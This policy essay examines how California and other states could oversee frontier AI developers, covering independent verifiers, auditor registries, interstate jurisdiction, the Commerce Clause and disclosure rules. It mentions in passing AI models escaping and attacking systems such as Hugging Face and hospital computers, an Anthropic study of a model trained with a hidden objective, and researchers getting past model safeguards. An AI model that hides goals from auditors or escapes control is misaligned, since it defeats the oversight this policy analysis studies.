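The federal government may know about dangers that state officials are not allowed to hear about. The White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), a June executive order, set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities. It lets federal agencies share the assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". It mentions state and local authorities only as possible users of cybersecurity tools, including advanced models. A developer could therefore learn that its model had done alarmingly well on a federal test without Cal OES finding out.

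Officials must generally have a federal security clearance and a specific need to know before they can read a classified finding. Governors can receive classified information without the usual background investigation, but most other state officials need a federal agency to sponsor them, and their clearances usually stop at the "secret" level. Cal OES probably has some cleared staff because it works with federal agencies on terrorism, but those staff may not handle SB 53. The National Security Agency, which helps run the tests, could also classify its findings above "secret".

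A clearance would solve only part of the problem. If an analyst learned from a classified test that a model could break into water utilities, the analyst could not tell an uncleared lawyer in the attorney general's office or include the finding in a public complaint. The developer could also leave the finding out of its published report, because SB 53 permits redactions that federal law requires.

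The federal government is publishing little that could fill the gap. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), the administration finalized its voluntary testing framework in August but did not release it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for records and reached an agreement with the administration in September, but the administration still withheld key documents (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). By November, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had stopped publishing its research (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that earlier federal testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency either.

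In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that some technical findings should stay classified, but wants the government to publish what triggers a review of a model and to announce promptly when a review leads to restrictions. State officials could use that information without security clearances. For instance, if they knew that a federal review had led to restrictions on a model, they could check whether the developer's public risk report gave any hint of a problem.

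## Can independent verifiers make up for missing state expertise?

California hopes to get some of the technical judgment it lacks from private bodies. Under SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, the state will approve independent verification organizations (verifiers) that developers can hire to examine their models. Verifiers can pay market salaries and don't have to follow civil service rules, so they should recruit specialists more easily than Cal OES. But the state has to decide which verifiers to trust, and that takes some of the same expertise as examining the models.

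### Regulatory markets

The approach draws heavily on the work of Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed that governments set the outcomes they want from AI companies and leave the technical rules to private regulators. The government would license several, and every company would have to buy regulatory services from one of them. The regulators would compete for clients, which should encourage them to find better and cheaper tests. The government would revoke the license of any regulator whose clients failed to achieve the required outcomes.

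For self-driving cars, a state could set a maximum number of crashes per million miles. One private regulator might test the software in simulations, while another might analyze data from cars on the road. After a year or two, the state could see which regulator's clients had cars that crashed less, even if its officials understood neither method.

A state can rank verifiers by how many crashes their clients cause because crashes are common. AI catastrophes are too rare for this, so a careless verifier could have a spotless record for years. The state could count near misses instead, but SB 53 doesn't require companies to report most of them. If the state can't count near misses, it has to judge the verifiers' methods directly.

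Competition could also favor lenient regulators, since companies choose which one to hire. The threat of losing their licenses is supposed to prevent this, but it only works if the government can recognize leniency.

### What SB 813 does

The early version of SB 813 was closer to Hadfield's model. The attorney general would have approved private bodies, for three years at a time, to certify AI models and withdraw certificates from models that fell short. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a record of the bill's successive versions, shows that if a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, sponsored the bill, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

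Lawmakers dropped both the certificates and the presumption. They also dropped a state commission that would have written the audit standards under a June 2026 version of the bill analyzed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The commission might have given the state a permanent body of public experts in AI. The final law instead assigns the audit standards to the Government Operations Agency, an existing body that oversees departments such as the Department of Technology.

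The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the agency to publish criteria for approving verifiers and procedures for suspending them. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the tests they plan to use. The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical staff and are independent of the companies they examine. It must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers probably know more than anyone else about testing frontier models, but they will help write the criteria for the verifiers who check their employers.

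SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire a verifier before releasing a model in California, and it doesn't require verifiers to tell the state what they find. Verifiers' annual reports cover their methods, funding and governance, and verifiers may redact sensitive details. Cal OES might therefore not find out if a verifier told a company that its monitoring was useless.

SB 813 is also slightly unclear about who can apply. It defines a verifier as a type of auditor that checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law, but adds that a verifier doesn't have to audit compliance to register. The agency will have to decide whether a group qualifies if it only tests models for dangerous capabilities.

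Verification can still affect a lawsuit over harm from an AI model, because an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action." If a hospital sued because a model had corrupted its records, the developer could tell the jury that a verifier had found its safeguards adequate. The hospital could reply that the verifier had tested an older version, or that the developer had ignored warnings in the verifier's report. The second reply could be very damaging, so a developer's lawyers might advise against commissioning a frank examination that no law requires.

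### What AB 1405 adds

AB 1405, which Newsom signed the same day, regulates auditors who check compliance with California's AI laws. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must set up a public registry where people can report misconduct by auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct these audits without registering. The agency can investigate auditors, remove them from the registry and refer them to the attorney general.

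Registered auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version of the law would also have barred them from taking a job there for 12 months after the audit. Under the final law, an auditor could apparently accept a job with the company within days of finishing the audit. Auditors also may not audit a company if they have an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, but this standard is harder to apply than a fixed waiting period.

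AB 1405 doesn't require developers to hire auditors either. So the first steady demand for auditors may come from Illinois, which will require yearly audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028.

### The executive order and the November report

SB 813 takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney. The bill gives the agency another year to publish its criteria. After the summer's incidents, Newsom decided this was too slow. In California's Executive Order N-9-26 of September 18, 2026, he moved the deadline for the criteria to May 1, 2027, and told the agency to finish setting up the auditor registry by December 1, 2027. Newsom leaves office in January, and the next governor could withdraw the order, but the deadlines in the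 two laws would remain.

Besides a wider definition of reportable incidents, the order asked officials to assess three possible changes to state law:

- Large frontier developers would have to let verifiers work inside their offices and carry out periodic audits there.
- Verifiers would check companies' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments.
- Frontier models would need a "kill switch," which verifiers would test on an ongoing basis.

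The kill switch revives part of SB 1047, the vetoed 2024 bill (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

Hadfield was one of the four outside experts who advised on the state's response (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). The Government Operations Agency published the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in November. Under the order, verifiers would have decided which standards were adequate for checking companies' documents. According to the Governor's summary, the report recommends that the state set baseline standards itself. This would give private bodies less control over the rules, but the state would need more expertise to write them. The standards would also apply to all AI developers, whereas most of SB 53 applies only to large ones.

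The table separates the measures that are already law from those that are still proposals.

| Measure | Status | Start |
|---|---|---|
| State approval of verifiers (SB 813) | Law | Criteria due January 1, 2028; the executive order says May 1, 2027 |
| Developers' use of verifiers | Voluntary | Once the state approves a verifier |
| Registry of AI auditors (AB 1405) | Law | Due January 1, 2029; the executive order says December 1, 2027 |
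| Ban on unregistered auditors (AB 1405) | Law | January 1, 2029 |
| Baseline standards set by the state | Proposal | None |
| Mandatory testing and verification during training, development and deployment | Proposal | None |
| Wider incident reporting | Proposal | None |
| State power to order an emergency shutdown | Proposal | None |
| State power to cap recursive self-improvement | Proposal | None |

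Legislators would have to settle some basic questions before enacting the proposals, such as whether to cap or ban recursive self-improvement. The governor's summary refers to a power to "cap" it, but Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI described the power as a ban, according to Newsroom America. A company might be able to keep using AI for most of its research under a cap, but not under a ban.

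Bullock and several safety groups praised the report, but the governor's office released the collection of comments that included theirs, so they are not a representative sample of opinion. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside audits of frontier AI, urged Newsom to call a special legislative session or act under existing powers. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that a California law passed in an ordinary session usually takes effect the following January. A bill passed in 2027 would apply from January 2028, unless two-thirds of legislators voted to make it urgent.

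### Who pays the verifier?

SB 813 lets developers pay their verifiers at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favorable report, but a verifier could still worry about losing the next contract. There are only about six large frontier developers, and a verifier with three equally valuable clients would lose a third of its income if one left.

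Financial auditors have faced the same problem even though they have far more clients. In 2000, Enron, a Texas energy company, paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. The total was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but Enron was a much bigger client for Andersen's Houston office. In early 2001, Andersen took one of its partners, Carl Bass, off Enron matters after Enron complained about his objections to its accounting. Enron went bankrupt that December. An inquiry by Enron's board found evidence that Andersen had not fulfilled its professional responsibilities.

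Andersen, Enron's auditor, collapsed too. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites this as evidence that auditors have a lot to lose from approving false accounts. The group, which testified in favor of outside audits in California, has a point, since going out of business is a severe penalty. But the risk evidently didn't deter Andersen, perhaps because the partners who dealt with Enron stood to lose a valuable client much sooner.

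Congress responded to Enron in 2002 by banning auditors from doing most consulting for the companies they audit and creating a board to inspect their work. The board's inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 46% of the audits reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Inspectors choose many audits because they are riskier, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Still, these rates are high for an old profession with detailed standards, and AI verification is a new field without them.

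Changing who chooses and pays the auditor can help. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in which the state regulator randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it is hard to know which mattered most.

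California could copy Gujarat's system by charging developers a fee, assigning verifiers itself and repeating some of their tests. SB 813 doesn't provide for any of this. The system would also be harder to run in California, because competent AI evaluators may disagree about what to test, whereas two competent people measuring the same smokestack should get similar results.

### Are there enough verifiers, and what can they see?

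California has not approved any verifiers, since it hasn't yet published the criteria. Nobody seems to have a reliable count of the organizations that might qualify. They could include METR, which investigated the July attack with Redwood Research, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Large accounting firms know how to run audits but would have to hire people who understand frontier models. METR has said it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations. This protects its independence, but it would be difficult for a whole industry to do the same.

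The work requires fairly few specialists. Suppose six developers each release four major models a year, and five specialists spend six weeks examining each one. That is 720 weeks of work, or about 16 full-time jobs. Stationing five more people at each company would bring the total to 46, less than half the technical staff of Britain's AI Security Institute in 2025. But California would be competing for these people with the developers and with other governments. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits.

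Even a verifier with good staff can honestly pass a dangerous model if the best available test misses the danger. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), by CDT, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, warns that it is still very difficult to build tests that reliably measure what evaluators want them to.

Access may be a bigger obstacle, because SB 813 gives verifiers no right to examine a developer's models or records. A developer can decide by contract how long a verifier has, which version it tests and whether it can read internal records. METR said it had only "limited access" to information about OpenAI's o3 model when it tested the model in 2025, according to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*.

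An experiment at Anthropic suggests that a verifier without deep access to a model could miss a serious problem. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, then asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, failed. With only four teams, the experiment is limited evidence.

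### Boeing and the limits of a small regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long relied on private experts, including Boeing employees who approve much of the company's design work on the government's behalf. While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing made an automatic flight-control system called MCAS much more powerful than it had first described to the FAA, and key FAA specialists didn't know about the change. MCAS contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people.

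An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. The FAA office responsible had about 45 people to oversee a Boeing unit of about 1,500. House committee investigators also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents with approval powers said they had perceived undue pressure.

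Verifiers will probably face less pressure than these employees, because SB 813 requires the state to consider whether they are free of the developer's control. But California could still miss important changes to a model. The FAA lost track of a critical change despite having decades of experience and 45 people in that office alone, and a frontier developer can modify a model much faster than Boeing can modify an aircraft.

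Defenders of delegation reply that the FAA could not do all this work itself. Its acting head told senators in 2019 that ending delegation would require roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Only one passenger died in a US airline accident between March 2009 and the end of 2018, while the FAA was delegating heavily. An expert committee that reviewed the 737 MAX for the transportation secretary recommended in 2020 that the FAA keep delegating. This is good evidence that delegation can work when a capable regulator supervises it.

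The argument about scale is weaker for frontier AI, because if about 46 specialists could do most of the work, California could afford to employ them directly. The better argument for private verifiers is that civil service pay and hiring rules might stop the state from recruiting those specialists, however much money it had.

### The skill a state has to keep

Supervising auditors could cost more than the state now plans to spend on SB 53. The Government Operations Agency estimated that a July 2025 version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). That is roughly two to four times the state's $2.8 million request for SB 53. The final law differs from that version, and the registry will cover auditors of many kinds of AI. Registration fees will pay some of the cost. If 50 auditors had to cover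 $5 million, each would owe $100,000 a year, which would be a minor expense for a large accounting firm but might be too much for a small nonprofit.

A small team could check verifiers without repeating all their work. Federal rules already require many medical laboratories to analyze samples whose contents the test organizers know. California could similarly give each verifier a model with a hidden flaw and see which verifiers find it. It could also have two verifiers examine the same model. If a model later caused an incident, the state could compare the verifier's report with what happened. Universities could build the test models, but the state would need people who could tell whether the flaws were realistic and the tests hard enough.

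The state would also need its own experts to set standards. Suppose one verifier recommends that developers restrict any model that gives a trained biologist substantial help with a pathogen, while another recommends restricting only models that would let an amateur complete the whole process. Scientists can estimate the risk of each rule, but how much risk Californians should accept is a political choice. Officials who can't follow the technical argument would probably adopt whichever rule the most persuasive verifier or company preferred.

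An emergency would leave even less time to find outside advice. A verifier might call the state at 2 a.m. and recommend shutting down a model that thousands of hospitals use. The developer might insist that the verifier has misread the logs, while a second verifier, which also works for a rival developer, says the danger is real. California would need at least one official on duty who could question both verifiers about the logs and judge their answers before the state issued an order.

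## How far does a state's authority reach over a worldwide company?

If California ordered a developer to shut down a model, the order might affect servers in Virginia, engineers in London and customers almost everywhere. Its success would depend on whether a California court could hear a case against the company, whether California law could govern the company's conduct elsewhere, and whether anyone could make the company obey. A state can have one of these powers without the others. For example, New York courts can hear any claim against a manufacturer headquartered in Manhattan, but New York's legislature can't set safety rules for the manufacturer's factory in Ohio.

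### Which courts can hear a case?

A court needs personal jurisdiction, meaning power over the particular defendant, and the Constitution's guarantee of due process limits that power. Courts in a state where a company is incorporated or has its headquarters can hear almost any claim against it. xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have their headquarters in California, according to xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), from a lawsuit against Colorado. Three are Delaware corporations and xAI is a Nevada company, so courts in those states have equally broad jurisdiction over them, but neither state has a frontier AI law to enforce.

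Courts in other states can generally hear only claims that relate to the company's business there. In 2021, the Supreme Court let people in Montana and Minnesota sue Ford in their own states over crashes there. Ford had sold the cars elsewhere, but it advertised, sold and repaired the same models in both states. Similarly, New York's attorney general could sue a developer there for selling subscriptions to New Yorkers without the required paperwork. An office in Manhattan would strengthen that case, but it wouldn't let New York courts hear a dispute about a training run in Texas that had no connection to New York.

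States can sometimes get broader jurisdiction over a company if it consents. In 2023, the Supreme Court allowed Pennsylvania to treat a company's registration to do business there as consent to lawsuits on any subject. New York and Illinois could try treating entry in their registers of large developers as similar consent, though neither state's register law appears to do so now.

AI agents complicate a state's authority over a company, because the state's courts can usually hear a claim about the company's conduct only if the company aimed that conduct at the state. If a model being tested in San Francisco breaks into a hospital's computers in Albany on its own, the developer can argue that it never aimed anything at New York. No court seems to have decided whether an agent's choice of target counts as the company's choice.

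### The dormant Commerce Clause

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have long inferred that states may not interfere too much with that commerce, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. Lawyers call this doctrine the dormant Commerce Clause. In a16z's *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, a discussion hosted by a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, the appellate lawyer Paul Mezzina divides it into three rules:

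- A state may not discriminate against businesses from other states. New Jersey, for instance, could not close its landfills to other states' garbage.
- A state may not regulate conduct with no sufficient connection to it, although lawyers now disagree about how much force this rule has.
- A state may not burden interstate commerce in a way that is clearly excessive compared with the law's local benefits.

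The balancing test comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in Arizona before shipping them, which would have required a new packing plant costing about $200,000. The state mainly wanted the fruit to carry Arizona's name, and the Supreme Court struck down the order. The Court later rejected an Iowa ban on 65-foot trucks, which were standard in neighboring states, because Iowa had almost no evidence that they were more dangerous than the trucks it allowed. In Mezzina's reading, judges look for warning signs such as a severe burden or a far-fetched benefit, and rarely try to put a number on either side.

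The most important recent case is the Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were confined in stalls too small to turn around in. Most of the farms were in other states, and the producers argued that California was in effect regulating farming in Iowa and North Carolina. The Court upheld the law, and no justice agreed that its practical effects in other states were enough to strike it down.

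According to Perault and Ramaswamy's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025), three justices wanted to abandon the Pike test and six wanted to keep it. Four of those six thought the alleged cost to producers, $290 million to $348 million, was high enough for the challenge to continue. The test therefore survived, but it is now harder for challengers to win with it.

*Ross* also left open whether a state may directly regulate conduct outside its borders. Mezzina compares California's actual law, which banned the *sale* of certain pork in California, with a hypothetical law that banned *raising* pigs inhumanely anywhere if the meat later reached California. The hypothetical law would be much easier to challenge. A ban on selling Californians an AI model that has not passed a certain test would resemble the actual law. A ban on training a model in Texas without that test, if Californians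 might later use it, would be closer to the hypothetical one. In 2025, a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law for this kind of overreach because it controlled the prices of drugs sold between out-of-state companies whenever the drugs eventually reached a Minnesota consumer.

### Would SB 53 and the RAISE Act survive?

SB 53 should easily pass the discrimination test. It applies the same rules to a developer in Texas as to one in San Francisco, and most of the companies that bear its costs are Californian.

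SB 53's geographic reach is a bigger problem, because the law has no provision limiting it to models that companies develop or deploy in California. Read literally, it would cover a developer in Seattle with no Californian customers. In a signing statement quoted by the Future of Privacy Forum, Governor Newsom defended the state's role in shaping AI policies "beyond our borders", and a challenger would probably quote him too. But California courts presume that a state law applies only within the state unless the legislature clearly provides otherwise, so they could read SB 53 as excluding the Seattle company. A company based in California does most of the regulated work there anyway, because that is where its staff write the framework and decide what to test, even if the chips are in Texas.

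Under Pike, the burden looks modest. If six large developers each spent $5 million a year on compliance, probably an overestimate, the total would be $30 million, about a tenth of the lowest estimate in the pork case. Many of them would have to do similar work without SB 53, since CSIS finds an emerging consensus among state and foreign rules on publishing safety frameworks. The local benefit is harder to show. California can cite the summer's escapes as evidence that the danger is real, but a challenger could reply that SB 53, as Cal OES reads it, did not require a report of the attack on Hugging Face. A court would still probably find some value in the published frameworks and risk reports.

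The RAISE Act has a clearer geographic limit. It covers only frontier models "developed, deployed, or operated in whole or in part in New York State", according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. MultiState thinks this narrower scope may help the law withstand legal challenges.

Perault and Ramaswamy, who work at a16z, argue that even this limit lets New York regulate training elsewhere. A developer could train a model in Seattle and never contract with anyone in New York. If another company then built a New York service on the model, someone could say that the model was "deployed" in New York and hold the original developer responsible. Developers who publish their weights are especially at risk because they can't control who uses the model or where. Perault and Ramaswamy also argue that the rules could make models worse by diverting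 engineers from routine safety problems to rare catastrophes, and that small companies would suffer most. The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* (2025) argues more broadly that the constitutional ban on extraterritorial laws rests on several clauses and might invalidate some state AI laws even if courts read the Commerce Clause narrowly.

Some of this criticism applies less to the current law than to the 2025 version Perault and Ramaswamy analyzed. That version required developers to implement safeguards against unreasonable risk. The amended act mostly requires disclosure, and its penalties apply only to large developers, so few startups have much to fear from it. The argument about a developer that never dealt with New York is stronger. A New York court could avoid the problem by reading "deployed" to mean deployed by the developer or its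 customers, but it might not.

The Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* adds that technology has weakened the case against state rules for online services. In 1997, a federal judge struck down a New York internet law partly because websites could not tell where their readers were. Companies can now locate users fairly well and vary their features by state. The Texas Law Review essay *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* likewise argues that the validity of state internet laws should depend partly on whether services can reliably do this.

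Location technology helps with rules about selling access to a model but not with rules about training, because a developer can't train one version for New York and another for Ohio without paying for most of the work twice. Disclosure rules largely avoid this problem, since a company can publish a report for New York without changing the model. But some of the powers that California officials proposed in November, such as mandatory testing during training and a cap on recursive self-improvement, would control how companies build models. Those powers would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge if California applied them to laboratories in other states.

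No developer appears to have challenged SB 53 or the RAISE Act under the Commerce Clause. The closest case is xAI's suit over a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. Besides making free speech and other claims, xAI argued that the law would apply if a healthcare company outside Colorado used its model, Grok, to make a medical decision about a visiting Colorado resident. The federal Justice Department sided with xAI, but its announcement relied on the Equal Protection Clause, not the Commerce Clause. The case is unlikely to settle the question soon, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported in April that xAI would file a new request for an injunction once Colorado had replaced the law or finished its regulations.

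Even some critics of state regulation doubt that the courts will help them. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025) describes "a significant retreat" by the Supreme Court since *Ross* and wants Congress and the executive branch to step in. The Cato Institute's *The Obstruction Doctrine* proposes a separate constitutional doctrine, partly because *Ross* narrowed the existing one. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, is more hopeful, arguing that AI involves interstate commerce and speech far more than pork does.

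### Four developers, and what a state could do about each

California has the most power over a developer based there. A court order binds the developer wherever its servers are, so a judge in San Francisco could order it to stop using rented servers in Virginia and fine it for contempt if it refused. In the hospital example, that would be much quicker than pursuing the company that owns the servers, which has broken no law and may not be subject to a California court in this dispute. Virginia courts have to honor California's final judgments, but an emergency order is not final. SB 53 doesn't provide a legal basis for the shutdown, so California would still need to find one elsewhere.

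New York has less power over a developer in Texas that sells to New Yorkers. It could sue over a missing report or seek an order keeping the model out of the state until the company filed its disclosure statement. The company could comply by blocking New York users, though some would get around the block with software that disguises their location. If the company ignored a penalty, New York could try to seize its property or payments from customers in the state. Collecting in Texas would be less certain, because states don't have to enforce each other's penal fines, and the company could argue that a civil penalty is one. New York would have a very weak legal case for an order to stop a training run in Texas unless it could show a close connection to harm in New York.

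A Chinese developer that publishes its weights is mostly beyond a state's reach. DeepSeek's models were below the computing threshold in October 2025, as Singer and Phillips-Robins noted, so the law may not apply to them. If a later model qualified, a state could sue over an app the company offered to the state's residents, but Chinese courts rarely enforce American judgments. Missouri won a judgment of about $24 billion against China in 2025 for hoarding protective equipment during the pandemic, and then had to look for Chinese assets to seize. A private company would lack some of a government's legal protections, but it might have nothing in the United States worth seizing.

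A court order can't recall model weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. States could instead regulate American companies that host the model or sell access to it, but the three frontier laws don't cover businesses that only host someone else's model. States can also refuse to use the model themselves, as Texas, New York and Virginia did when they banned DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025. Those bans protect state computers but have little effect on anyone else.

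A state can't block sales of a model that the company uses only internally. That makes little difference to California's jurisdiction over a developer based there, and SB 53 already requires summaries of the risks from internal use. If the developer is in Texas and nobody develops or uses the model in New York, the RAISE Act probably doesn't cover that model. New York might first learn about the model when it attacked a computer in the state. The state's attorney general could then try to sue under general laws, but the company would dispute whether it had aimed anything at New York.

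### Would companies move or withdraw?

A company could respond to a strict state law by moving its headquarters, by refusing to serve the state's residents, or both. A California company that took only one of these steps would remain partly subject to the state's authority. California could still regulate its sales to Californians after a move to Austin, or its San Francisco laboratory if it only stopped those sales.

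Technology companies sometimes leave a state. Tesla moved its headquarters from California to Texas in 2021, though it kept a large factory and many engineers in California. In 2024, Elon Musk said that SpaceX and the social network X would also move, citing a California law about schools and students' gender identity. But xAI, Musk's AI company, still listed Palo Alto as its headquarters in April 2026, six months after Newsom signed SB 53. No large developer appears to have moved because of SB 53, which is decent evidence that its current requirements are not a strong reason to leave.

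California also has some power to keep companies from leaving. OpenAI needed Attorney General Rob Bonta's cooperation when it restructured, and in October 2025 he announced that the company had committed to staying in California. A state can't count on having similar bargaining power over other developers.

Withdrawals are easier, since a company only has to block users. Pornhub blocked visitors from Texas in 2024 rather than follow the state's age-verification law. In 2023, OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the privacy regulator, then restored access with changes. Meta withheld some AI models from the European Union in 2024 because it considered the rules unpredictable. So a threat to withdraw can be credible when a law affects the core of a product or a company can't tell what the law requires.

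Leaving California over SB 53 would make little financial sense. The state produces 14.5% of US economic output, according to an older Brookings article. If a company's $500 million in American revenue were distributed the same way, it would give up about $72 million a year to avoid a law whose maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. But if California capped the use of AI to design new models, a developer that expected to fall six months behind its competitors might well move its research team out of the state, and it could still sell the finished model there.

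### Powers that only the federal government has

The federal government can act worldwide in ways that no state can. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a license to provide two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person. Fortune (2026) reported that the restriction covered foreigners inside the United States and some of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by turning the models off for everyone, and did so that night.

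The dispute had begun about a day earlier. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary about it (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics about the security concern. The Commerce Department ended the restriction on June 30 (Digital Policy Alert, 2026), and Fable 5 became publicly available again that day after 18 days offline.

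California could not have done this under SB 53, even though Anthropic is based in San Francisco. But the federal government's authority was uncertain. The order relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and lawyers disagree about whether a foreigner's use of a model on an American server counts as an export, because the software never leaves the country. An Anthropic customer sued on June 23, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers. The order also formally restricted only foreign persons, and Americans lost access because of how Anthropic had to comply. It is therefore weak evidence that the government has a general power to shut down a dangerous model within the United States.

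Anthropic's difficulty in this episode was with users' nationality, so it does not undermine the argument that companies can tailor their services to each state. A company can often tell that a user is in Ohio, but it is much harder to tell whether that user is a citizen.

Federal export controls can limit the chips that foreign developers buy, which probably affects a Chinese laboratory far more than a New York penalty would. The federal government has the intelligence agencies and the classified test results, and it alone can negotiate a treaty with China. States that pursue their own foreign policy risk losing in court. In 2000, the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalized bidders for state contracts if they did business with Burma. The Court ruled that the law interfered with federal sanctions.

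### Does frontier AI belong to Congress?

These powers are the basis of the national security argument for federal control. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, call for decisive action by Congress, "not just states", on a technology central to national security and foreign relations. A stolen model could endanger people in all 50 states, and state officials may not know which foreign government is trying to steal it. If California's limits slowed American developers while Chinese ones continued, the whole country would bear the consequences of a decision made by a state with about 12% of its people. Perault and Ramaswamy would have Congress govern the national AI market and states police harmful uses within their borders.

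That division gives states a clear role, but it would leave nobody supervising the development of frontier models until Congress acted. Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, argues that without congressional action, states have an opportunity, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect their residents. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, an opinion article by a state senator, criticizes Congress for doing "almost nothing". It cites a poll in which 82% of voters supported a *federal* agency to regulate AI, which is good evidence that voters want AI regulated, but not that they want states to regulate it.

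The national security argument is much stronger against some state powers than others. If California ordered a developer to stop a training run, it could unknowingly disrupt work the Pentagon was relying on. An incident report to Cal OES is far less likely to disrupt such work, especially since SB 53 yields to conflicting federal contracts and lets companies redact their published documents for national security. The June action also gives states a reason not to leave everything to the federal government, which stopped two models within hours but, Rasser argues, had no trusted, standardized process for judging whether they were dangerous.

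## Does the First Amendment limit what states can demand?

A developer based in San Francisco can't easily deny California's power over it, but it can object that the state is forcing it to speak. The First Amendment bars federal and state governments from abridging the freedom of speech, and the Supreme Court applies it to companies as well as people. It also protects a right not to speak. In 1943, the Court ruled that West Virginia could not make schoolchildren salute the flag and recite the pledge. When California makes a company publish an account of how its models could cause mass deaths, the company can claim a version of the same right.

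Courts apply tests of different strictness to claims that a disclosure requirement violates the First Amendment, and the outcome often depends on which test the judge chooses. If courts accepted every such claim, they would have to strike down requirements for ingredient lists and drug warnings.

### Three levels of review

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require the missing information, reasoning that advertisers have very little interest in withholding facts about their own services. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, compare this test with two harder ones:

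| Test | When courts use it | What the state has to show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |
| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*) | Other commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Most other laws that dictate what someone says | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |

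States usually win under *Zauderer* and rarely win under strict scrutiny. A state defending a disclosure law therefore wants the judge to treat the disclosure as factual and uncontroversial commercial speech. Commercial speech is, at its core, speech that proposes a sale.

The Supreme Court made that harder in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed crisis pregnancy centers, which oppose abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. Although the notice was accurate, the Court refused to apply *Zauderer*, because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the centers' own, and because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". The Court added that it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings or factual disclosures about commercial products. California would probably rely on that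 sentence to defend an AI law.

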